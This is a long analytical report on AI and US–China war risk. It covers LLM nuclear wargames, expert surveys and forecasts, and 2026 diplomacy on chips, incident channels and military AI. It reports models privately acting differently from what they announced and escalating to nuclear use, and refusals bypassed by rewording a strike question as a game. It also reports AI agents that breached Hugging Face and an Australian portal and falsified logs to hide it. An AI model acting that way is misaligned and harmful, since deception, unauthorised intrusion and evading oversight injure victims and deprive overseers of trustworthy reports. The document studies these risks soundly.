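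Payne's own experiment used much newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each of the 21 games, two players led opposing nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. The crises included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a government's survival. Twelve games had a deadline, and the other nine could last up to 40 turns.

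Each turn had the same steps:

1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It privately chose what it would actually do, which could be something else.

Both sides moved at the same time, each choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, with no numbers to show which were more extreme. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or a disobedient commander. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew that the action was unintended.

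### How often the models used nuclear weapons

Payne distinguishes tactical nuclear weapons, which forces would use on or near a battlefield, from strategic attacks on the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Strategic nuclear threat or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
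| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, by the fourth turn of a crisis about a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the program made an already extreme choice worse.

Eight of the options were concessions, from a small gesture to surrender, but none of the three models chose one in 329 turns of play, even when it was losing. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. On this evidence, none of them would have advised the American president to back down over Taiwan, as happens in "Multipolar world".

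Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. It was restrained in its four games against other models without a deadline and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline and reached the tactical nuclear level in all eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered a large nuclear campaign just before time ran out. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it carried out.

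A government that expects its rival to have superintelligence by next spring faces something like a deadline, so this result would be worrying if it held more generally. But Payne points out that each deadline was tied to a particular crisis scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

### How the models reasoned

The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. In one game, it explained a sudden nuclear threat by describing itself as a declining power that could not risk accepting its rival's gains. This resembles the reasoning of the declining state in Fearon's model.

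The models also misread each other. GPT-5.2 wrote in its notes that Claude failed to act as it had signalled because of poor self-control, although Claude had described this in its own notes as deliberate. Gemini described its unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". Payne found that threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and that conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. If governments behaved the same way, MAIM's threats of sabotage would be more likely to provoke a rival than to restrain it.

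### Objections to the experiments

Panda and Reddie object that games between language models provide data about language models, not about the people who fight wars. Payne largely agrees and calls his subject "machine psychology". His results are therefore weak evidence about how a human president would behave, but more relevant to what an AI adviser might tell a president.

The models may have learned to escalate from the texts they were trained on. Panda and Reddie note that the best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts would learn the threats but not the doubts. This explanation is plausible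 but not reassuring, because an AI adviser would have learned from the same texts.

The wording of the task also affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game between two imaginary countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The experiment then changed only the language of the game, and the paper's title suggests that models were less likely to recommend a strike when asked in Japanese.

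Critics could conclude that the models treat these crises as games and would be more careful with a real one. But the result also shows that a refusal is a poor safeguard, since a change of wording can remove it. Wording can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that two simple changes by the user greatly reduced it in a wargame like Rivera's.

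Payne has some evidence that his results do not depend entirely on one set of instructions. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Google's model was also ruthless, OpenAI's trusting to its own detriment, and Anthropic's flexible, though those were older models playing a much simpler game.

The scoring raises further doubts because it gives a model playing to win good reason to escalate. In one game Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of 12 turns, but GPT-5.2 then won outright by making a strategic nuclear threat. Payne's categories also appear to be cumulative, so a model that made a strategic threat without firing a tactical weapon would still count as having passed the tactical level. Panda and Reddie's figure of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games may therefore be too high.

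Nobody dies in a wargame, which affects how people play as well as how language models do. But people also have experience and a fear of nuclear war, while a model has only its training and instructions. The experiments are good evidence that these models had no dependable restraint of their own. We can't infer much from them about how often a model would recommend using nuclear weapons in a real crisis, where officials would write the instructions and could ignore the answer.

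Most of these tests also begin when a crisis is already under way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. The first two subjects are more relevant to whether AI advisers would help two rivals reach a truce.

### Automated command and nuclear launch

AI could leave leaders less time to decide, because automated forces react faster than people can confer. The shorter time makes direct war more likely only if people hand the decision to a machine or approve whatever it recommends. A president with five minutes to respond to a warning can still choose to wait if enough of the country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

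In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use them. Russia did not join either statement.

The American, British and French pledge covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the order to fire, while the US–China pledge mentions only the decision. A government could therefore respect the US–China pledge while AI systems detected the attack, judged whether it was real and drew up the options. Neither pledge is a treaty or provides for inspections, and outsiders would find it hard to check how much a general relied on a computer.

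Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that was losing ground might break such a pledge. It might even see automation as an advantage. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system backs it, because people have less chance to back out. A government that feared a disarming attack could therefore make its threats more convincing by giving up some control, but this would also make an accidental war more likely.

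Deference is harder to prevent than delegation because it doesn't require anyone to change the rules. The American staff who dismissed more than a thousand false alarms during the Cold War might have found that harder if an AI system with an excellent record had classified one as real. Rendall and colleagues accept that AI could make some decisions more rational, but warn that systems short of superintelligence may miss things that people grasp intuitively. They cite Payne's earlier argument that an AI that assumed a perfectly rational opponent might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

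The pledges also leave out conventional and cyber forces. In "Hot war", these forces are automated and retaliate within seconds, long before either president considers a nuclear weapon. Two governments could keep every promise about nuclear launch and still let machines start the war that led to the nuclear decision. If one of those machines attacked by mistake, the other side, like the models in Payne's games, could see what its opponent had done but not whether it was intentional.

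## Forecasts and expert surveys

A wargame cannot show how likely a war is, so any probability has to come from people's judgement. Some researchers survey experts and count how many expect an event, while others ask forecasters how probable it is. Both methods produce percentages, but the share of experts who expect an event is not the same as its probability.

Suppose 40 of 100 experts put the chance of war at 55 per cent, and the other 60 put it at 5 per cent. If each has to answer yes or no, 40 per cent will say they expect war, although the group's average estimate is 25 per cent. If all 100 put the chance at 55 per cent, all would say yes.

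### What experts expect by the mid-2030s

Every year the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveys strategists and foresight specialists about the next ten years. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 447 people surveyed in November and December 2025. Seven per cent expect the United States to be the dominant power in 2036, and 4 per cent expect China to be. About nine in ten expect either two rival blocs or several centres of power.

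Yet 58 per cent expect that by 2036 there will be AGI, which the survey defined as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". Since about 89 per cent expect no dominant power, at least 47 per cent must expect AGI without a dominant power. This group makes up at least four-fifths of those who expect AGI. They may think AGI will spread quickly, or arrive too late to change the balance of power by 2036.

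More than 40 per cent of respondents expect a world war, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts. The share was about the same a year earlier, in the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035*. Of those who expect one, only 43 per cent (about 17 per cent of all respondents) think it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. A quarter think it would start in eastern Europe, where a war might not involve China.

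Seventy per cent of respondents think China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, the same share as in the first survey in the series, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2033*. Aylward and colleagues treat the latest figure as a sign of growing danger because it is up from 50 per cent two years earlier, but that rise only returned it to its original level. The share who strongly agree has risen, though, from 12 to 21 per cent.

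The respondents to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) are an unusual group, with about three-quarters over 50 and 231 American citizens, two Taiwanese and one Chinese among them. Yan Xuetong, a prominent Chinese scholar, is less gloomy. In *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (2026), he predicts an intense but managed rivalry, with growing competition over AI and a lower risk of direct war. His forecast, which is one person's view, describes sustained polarisation.

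The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, asked more directly about AI in its questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, mostly from North America, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents answered the question "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" by moving a slider that ran from two or three actors able to build the most advanced systems to dozens.

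Forty-six per cent of respondents leaned towards concentration and 54 per cent towards diffusion, with only 10 per cent near the middle. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future*, suggest that those who lean towards concentration expect progress to keep depending on ever more computing power, while those who lean towards diffusion expect breakthroughs that make advanced AI small and cheap. Views also differed by age, with 61 per cent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expecting concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or older.

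A world led by both the United States and China would count as concentrated on this scale, so we can infer little from the 46 per cent about how many people expect one state to dominate.

CFR also asked about the effects of a military conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China, on which the written scenarios offer almost no help. Brandt and Segal report that 53 per cent thought it would concentrate AI capability further, perhaps because both governments would invest more and guard their advances more closely. But the question covered crises as well as wars, and a war that destroyed data centres in both countries might have the opposite effect.

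Survey respondents generally thought that putting AI into military systems makes war between great powers more likely. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found a similar view among 111 national security practitioners, most of whom had worked for the US government. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of them thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The result doesn't show how large an increase they expected. Someone who thought AI would raise the risk from 10 to 11 per cent would give the same answer as someone who expected it to reach 40.

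### Forecasts of a war between the United States and China

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' probability estimates for future events. For the question *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021), the combined estimate of 575 forecasters was 15 per cent in November 2025, up from 9 per cent in December 2024.

An older Metaculus question, *Will there be active warfare between the United States and China* (2020), covers the period before 2027. Its estimate fell from 4 to 2.5 per cent over the same eleven months, as the time remaining shortened. If both questions define war in the same way, the implied chance of a war starting between 2027 and the end of 2034, assuming none starts earlier, rose from about 5 to 13 per cent. Forecasters seem to have become more worried about the years in which many people expect AGI, although these numbers do not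 show that AI was the reason.

The estimates are not fully consistent. Sixty forecasters gave a 15 per cent chance of a US–China war before 2050, and the larger group gave the same chance of a war before 2035. Any war before 2035 is also a war before 2050, so together the two figures would imply no risk between 2035 and 2050. If the yearly risk implied by the 2035 forecast continued, the chance by 2050 would be about 35 per cent.

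Metaculus users also seem much less worried about Taiwan than the Atlantic Council's respondents. In October 2024, 1,260 forecasters on Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) put the chance of an American military response at 65 per cent. If any such response counted as a war, and the chance of a US–China war from all causes was 9 per cent, the chance of an invasion could be at most about 14 per cent. At about the same time, 65 per cent of the Atlantic Council's respondents thought China would try to take the island by force. Part of this difference comes from comparing a probability with a share of people, but it seems too large for that to explain all of it, since someone who agrees that China "will" invade presumably thinks the chance is above one-half.

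A group of 28 forecasters put the chance of nuclear conflict involving the United States, China or Taiwan before 2035 at 1.5 per cent. Since the forecast for war was 15 per cent, they seem to think at most about one US–China war in ten would become nuclear.

Shorter-term estimates can look more alarming because they cover milder events. Experts whom CFR consulted put the chance of a crisis between China and Taiwan in 2026 at 50 per cent or more, but such a crisis could occur without any fighting.

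### Two individual views of the endings

Two online essays divide the future by how the AI race ends. Each gives one person's view.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* distinguishes three outcomes. In the unipolar outcome, one state gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. In the multipolar outcome, no state dominates for the rest of the century. In the third, humanity is destroyed or loses control of its future, most likely to AI.

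The author thinks the leading project has a two-thirds chance of aiming for dominance and a one-third chance of aiming for a multipolar world. A bid for dominance has only a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe, because haste leaves little time for safety, while the multipolar route has a three-in-four chance. The calculation is:

- Unipolar: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 per cent.
- Multipolar: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 per cent.
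- Catastrophe: the remaining 7/12, or about 58 per cent.

The ranking depends heavily on a guess about how likely a bid for dominance is to avoid catastrophe. If that chance were 50 per cent, the unipolar outcome would rise to 33 per cent and overtake the multipolar one.

The author's multipolar world is also much friendlier than sustained polarisation. In most of the stories that illustrate it, the nuclear powers share a superintelligence or reach an agreement that binds them all. The author does not treat war as a separate outcome. The author allows for a nuclear war that sets civilisation back by decades or centuries, but expects the survivors to face the same choice again eventually.

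*Trajectories to 2036*, written around 2022, treats war as a separate ending. Its other endings include dominance by one state, an "AI condominium" in which the United States and China cooperate, and a world where each country has its own population of human-level AI systems. The paper gives no probabilities because its author found no rigorous way to estimate them. Its chart also leaves out some possible paths, so the probabilities of those shown would not add up to 100 per cent.

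### The figures side by side

The table separates shares of respondents from probabilities.

| Source | When, and how many people | Event and horizon | Figure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aylward and colleagues | Late 2025, 447 | One dominant power in 2036 | 7% United States, 4% China | Share of respondents |
| Aylward and colleagues | Late 2025, 447 | Bipolar or multipolar world in 2036 | About 90% | Share of respondents |
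| Aylward and colleagues | Late 2025, 447 | World war within ten years | More than 40% | Share of respondents |
| Aylward and colleagues | Late 2025, 447 | China tries to take Taiwan by force within ten years | 70% | Share of respondents |
| Brandt and Segal | April to June 2026, 362 | Advanced AI in 2035: a few actors or dozens | 46% a few, 54% dozens | Share of respondents |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | April to July 2026, 111 | AI raises the risk of US–China escalation | 54% | Share of respondents |
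| MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | November 2025, 575 | US–China war before 2035 | 15% | Probability |
| Metaculus | November 2025, 294 | Active US–China warfare before 2027 | 2.5% | Probability |
| Metaculus | November 2025, 28 | Nuclear conflict involving the United States, China or Taiwan before 2035 | 1.5% | Probability |
| Metaculus | October 2024, 1,260 | American military response, if China invades Taiwan before 2035 | 65% | Conditional probability |
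| *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* | One person | Lasting result of the race to superintelligence | 17% unipolar, 25% multipolar, 58% catastrophe | Probability |

### Why the figures cannot simply be combined

None of the war forecasts in the table gives separate probabilities for a future in which AI shifts the balance of power and one in which it does not. Most of the questions about AI do not cover the probability of war. Adding extra risk for AI to the 15 per cent from Metaculus would count the same danger twice, because forecasters who worry about AI have presumably allowed for it already.

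The overall chance of war depends on three quantities. Let s be the chance that AI causes a large shift in power before 2035, w₁ the chance of war if it does, and w₀ the chance of war if it does not. Then

chance of war = s × w₁ + (1 − s) × w₀.

The next table uses invented inputs to show three views that all give a 15 per cent chance of war when s is 40 per cent. The last column shows the chance of war under each view if s rises to 80 per cent.

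| View of an AI-driven power shift | War if it happens (w₁) | War if it does not (w₀) | Chance of war if s = 40% | Chance of war if s = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It frightens the weaker state into attacking | 30% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| It makes no difference | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| It persuades the weaker state to give in | 6% | 21% | 15% | 9% |

Three forecasters could therefore agree on the overall figure and disagree completely about AI. News of a breakthrough would make one of them more worried about war and another less worried. The last row matches the case in bargaining theory where war would be so ruinous that the declining state submits. Burdette and Demelash judge the risk of preventive war to be low, but they give no number for either w₁ or w₀, so their judgement does not resolve the disagreement.

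The 58 per cent figure cannot be used as a value for s either. It is the share of people who expect AGI, and AGI might arrive without shifting power much between states that both had it.

Forecasters could estimate w₁ and w₀ directly. Metaculus has hosted questions of this form. In one, *US-China war before 2035?*, the user will_aldred asked how likely war would be with and without an American sea-launched cruise missile. Six people answered, and their combined estimate was a 10 per cent chance of war with the missile and 4 per cent without it. Even a much larger group's estimates would need careful interpretation, because the United States might deploy such a missile when relations were already deteriorating. Similarly, AI might shift power most in a world where the two governments had already stopped cooperating, and the forecast could not show whether the shift in power or the lack of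 cooperation made war more likely.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes work with Metaculus's professional forecasters on AI in nuclear command systems and on confidence-building measures between the United States and China. The forecasters estimate whether such measures would succeed, which is a different question from how likely war is.

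### How accurate such forecasts are

We can hardly test a forecast of a rare event by waiting for the result. Suppose one forecaster gives a US–China war before 2035 a 3 per cent chance and another gives it 15 per cent. If there is no war, that result will favour the first forecaster by a factor of only about 1.14, because the first gave peace a 97 per cent chance and the second gave it 85 per cent.

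Researchers judge forecasters on many other questions and hope that the skill carries over. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-range forecasts were little better than simple rules, such as assuming that things would carry on as before. The best forecasters in later tournaments did much better, but mostly on questions that would be settled within about a year. Their record is therefore a better reason to trust a forecast about 2027 than one about 2035.

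A high score can also come from easy questions. Yan reviewed his own earlier predictions for the period to 2023 and graded them 82.3 per cent accurate. Someone who had predicted each year since the Korean War that the United States and China would not go to war would have scored 100 per cent, without knowing anything useful about when a war might start.

Expert opinion can also change quickly. In a single year, the share of the Atlantic Council's respondents who expected nobody to use nuclear weapons in the following decade rose from 52 to 78 per cent. Aylward and colleagues suggest that respondents had become less worried about particular countries, especially Russia. The change may have been a sensible response to events, but it shows that a ten-year forecast can depend heavily on when people answer.

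Even slow, well-measured changes in power are hard to predict. Before the pandemic, Bloomberg Economics expected China's economy to overtake America's by the early 2030s, but in 2023 it moved the date to the mid-2040s. Most respondents to the Atlantic Council's survey still expect China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Two of the Council's economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, think this forecast is very likely wrong. They calculate that at 2025 growth rates, China would overtake the United States in 2041.

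Forecasters have made the opposite mistake with AI, expecting change too late. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both specialists and forecasters with strong records thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025. Two of the institute's staff also worked on the survey of national security practitioners, in which 63 per cent expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80 per cent by 2035. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that these dates are close to professional forecasters' own. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since the practitioners may have read the forecasts.

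If forecasters are still underestimating AI, a large shift in power before 2035 is more likely than they think. Whether they should also raise their estimates of the risk of war depends on how they expect the weaker state to respond.

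## What governments have done up to December 2026

The US and Chinese governments have already made choices about chips, diplomacy and military AI. We can compare those choices with the four assumptions behind "Arms race", a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations. "Arms race" assumes that both governments treat AI as the most important security asset, that China tries frantically to catch up, that neither side can verify what the other is doing, and that the US uses chips as a weapon.

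Official statements are weak evidence of what a government believes, because a politician can talk about winning a race without giving anything up. Stronger evidence comes from actions that require a sacrifice, such as blocking sales by the country's own companies or opening its laboratories to foreign inspectors.

### AI as the supreme security asset

American leaders talk much as the scenario assumes. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A day earlier, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that rushing safety rules into law would lose the race to China, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reported that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American AI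 companies "our shield", meaning that their lead was the best protection against foreign AI.

American policy is more mixed than this language suggests. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The President in "Arms race" sets up a similar programme. In public at least, the Trump administration has instead left the most advanced AI to private companies. It also licenses some AI chips for sale to China and discusses AI with Beijing as part of trade talks.

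The administration may not think AI will decide everything, or it may feel safe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China. If Chan is right, Washington could lose interest in talking as China narrows that lead.

Trump's remarks on regulating AI have been mixed. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", but he also said "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the same week, he reportedly said he and President Xi Jinping both wanted regulations.

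Xi talks more about the dangers of AI. In June 2026 he warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in July he said that countries must work together to keep it under human control. But his government has rejected calls to slow down. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees these calls as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

Beijing has some grounds for that suspicion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for slower AI development, but he also wanted democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they had room to slow down. On those terms, China would have to stay behind. Its Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. We cannot tell from this exchange whether China would also refuse a slowdown that left the two countries level.

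### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

Recent Chinese figures fit the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is not visibly racing to superintelligence. An industry ministry official said more than 30 per cent of large manufacturers now use AI, a year after the government began a campaign to spread it through factories. TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*, a Turkish report of his speech, adds that Chinese companies have developed more than 400 models of humanoid robot in that time and sold over 100 million phones, computers and other devices with AI features.

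The ministry is responsible for industry, though, so one would expect it to talk about factories. Its official also promised continued support for high-end chips, algorithms and longer-term research, such as work on brain-inspired AI. A country might want all of these for economic growth, superintelligence, or both.

The most advanced American AI chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a tier below Nvidia's best. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders because China was building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

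A government that expected superintelligence within two years would presumably want every chip it could get, so the low orders suggest that China's leaders expect a longer contest, or that they worry more about depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off. In 2025 Chinese regulators had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip.

Chinese companies may not need many H200s if they can rent or smuggle better chips, which would make the low orders less reassuring. Bessent also had a reason to stress the low orders, since they make the American licences look harmless.

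Other evidence suggests that China has not accepted being second to the United States in AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies.

China seems to be making a determined effort to build its own chips and to use AI in its factories and armed forces. The effort is not frantic, since China is leaving available chips unbought. But this evidence cannot rule out a secret programme like the one in "Arms race", which would not show up in ministry speeches or licensed orders.

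### Chips as a weapon

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and a few months later it allowed them again. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 if the US government received a quarter of the revenue, thereby treating the chips partly as a source of income.

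A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent time on it in a foreign data centre. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened policy again by restricting this remote access and increasing its scrutiny of chip exports to several other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

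The timing suggests that domestic politics played a part in the new rule, which may owe as much to a scandal in Washington as to any plan for winning a race. Shortly before the rule, Jensen Huang had resigned as head of Nvidia after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman whom Mint describes as a suspected Chinese agent. US officials are investigating possible chip smuggling, and Bessent had publicly pointed to the Commerce Department's failure to blacklist a company linked to the businesswoman.

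Even so, the controls are more convincing evidence of rivalry than any speech, because they cost American companies sales and successive administrations have kept them in some form for four years. They could help the United States become dominant by widening its lead in computing power. They also give China a lasting reason to build a separate chip industry, and two separate industries would suit a world of hostile blocs.

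China has leverage of its own because it processes most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. It tightened export controls on them in 2025. After the Washington summit of September 2026, the two governments were still discussing American complaints about shortages, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the White House statement. Each country can expect retaliation if it restricts exports to the other, which probably makes both a little more cautious.

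#### Taiwan's factories

Both countries' plans depend on Taiwan. Its leading chipmaker, TSMC, has started making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still on the island, so an AI race adds to the danger of war there.

A common counterargument is that the factories protect Taiwan, because both powers need them and a war would probably destroy them. Export controls weaken this protection, because American companies would lose the source of their best AI chips, while Chinese companies already have to manage largely without them. China would still have plenty of reason to hold back, since it would lose many ordinary chips for cars and electronics and much of its foreign trade.

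The 2026 summits have not resolved the underlying dispute between the United States and China. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, saw little sign of meaningful progress on the core disagreements.

### Talks without verification

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI. Two years later, after the Beijing summit, China announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but the White House did not confirm the agreement.

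The dialogue began in September 2026, during trade negotiations in the United States. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the dialogue took place within the regular economic and trade consultations. So the talks have senior sponsors who already know each other, but a dispute over tariffs could easily interrupt them.

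Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington. The two leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. A Manila Times report, reprinted as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), called the summit "short on breakthroughs". The summit's other results included lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal.

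The governments did not settle on one name for the dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers only to a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference may be only branding. The American label covers AI in general, so it does not show that the two sides are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

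According to InfoCom, the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define an "incident" or specify what information each side would share. The lack of a definition could cause trouble, since an incident might be a stolen model, a hacked power station or a crash in the markets. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, the US government would have to decide whether to report it, and China whether to believe the explanation.

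Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the US and China first need rules that make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and find technical staff to run the channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, who distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks and says that anything affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

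The two sides may also want different things from the talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue a dialogue would serve US security, partly because it would show Washington how far China has advanced and where it is vulnerable. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but also a reason for Chinese officials to say little.

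Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared methods would help a little with verification, because each government could better understand the other's results. But each would still have to trust that the other had tested its most dangerous model and reported the result honestly.

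The next formal dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days earlier, Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was still suggesting that the two sides discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Public reports up to early December did not establish whether the meeting took place or what it produced.

Neither government has announced any inspection of the other's AI projects, so the scenario's assumption about verification holds. McGuire thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows, and Chan calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

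### The understanding on military AI

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons by also covering conventional and cyber forces.

How much further depends on the wording, and Bessent gave more than one version. He said in one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

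The second version allows a general to order an attack in which a swarm of drones chooses its own targets, because a person launched the operation. The first version seems to forbid this, but an officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets an hour without examining them might still satisfy it. Liao warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

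VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither side is known to have given up a weapon or changed a command system because of it. The agreement may make a fully automated attack harder to justify politically, but generals planning for war could not rely on it.

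### When AI agents cross borders

The incident channel became more urgent in 2026 because AI agents caused security breaches that no government had ordered. In July, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a private company. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents falsified logs to hide their activity. Another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health data.

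News of the Australian breach broke on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argued that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems taking hostile action without a political decision behind them. The breach had happened in June, about three months before the public heard of it. A hotline cannot help if nobody notices an incident or the company responsible does not disclose it.

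Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have more. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that this was not deliberate. China would know that American strategists have openly discussed sabotaging rivals' AI projects, so it might reasonably doubt an American claim that the software had acted by itself.

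Deliberate hacking adds to the suspicion. Bessent says people are using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks, and he gives this as a reason to keep American companies ahead. In September a team of American researchers used AI to find a flaw in WeChat, an app with more than 800 million users in China. Finding a flaw is not an attack, but it shows the affected government that foreigners could have exploited it.

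Data centres have also become targets in a conventional war. In March 2026, during the conflict that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran, Amazon said that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. As in "Hot war", the strikes came only after fighting had begun. They set a precedent for hitting commercial computing sites, but they are little evidence of whether China or the United States would risk attacking those of a nuclear-armed opponent.

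### Blocs and the countries between them

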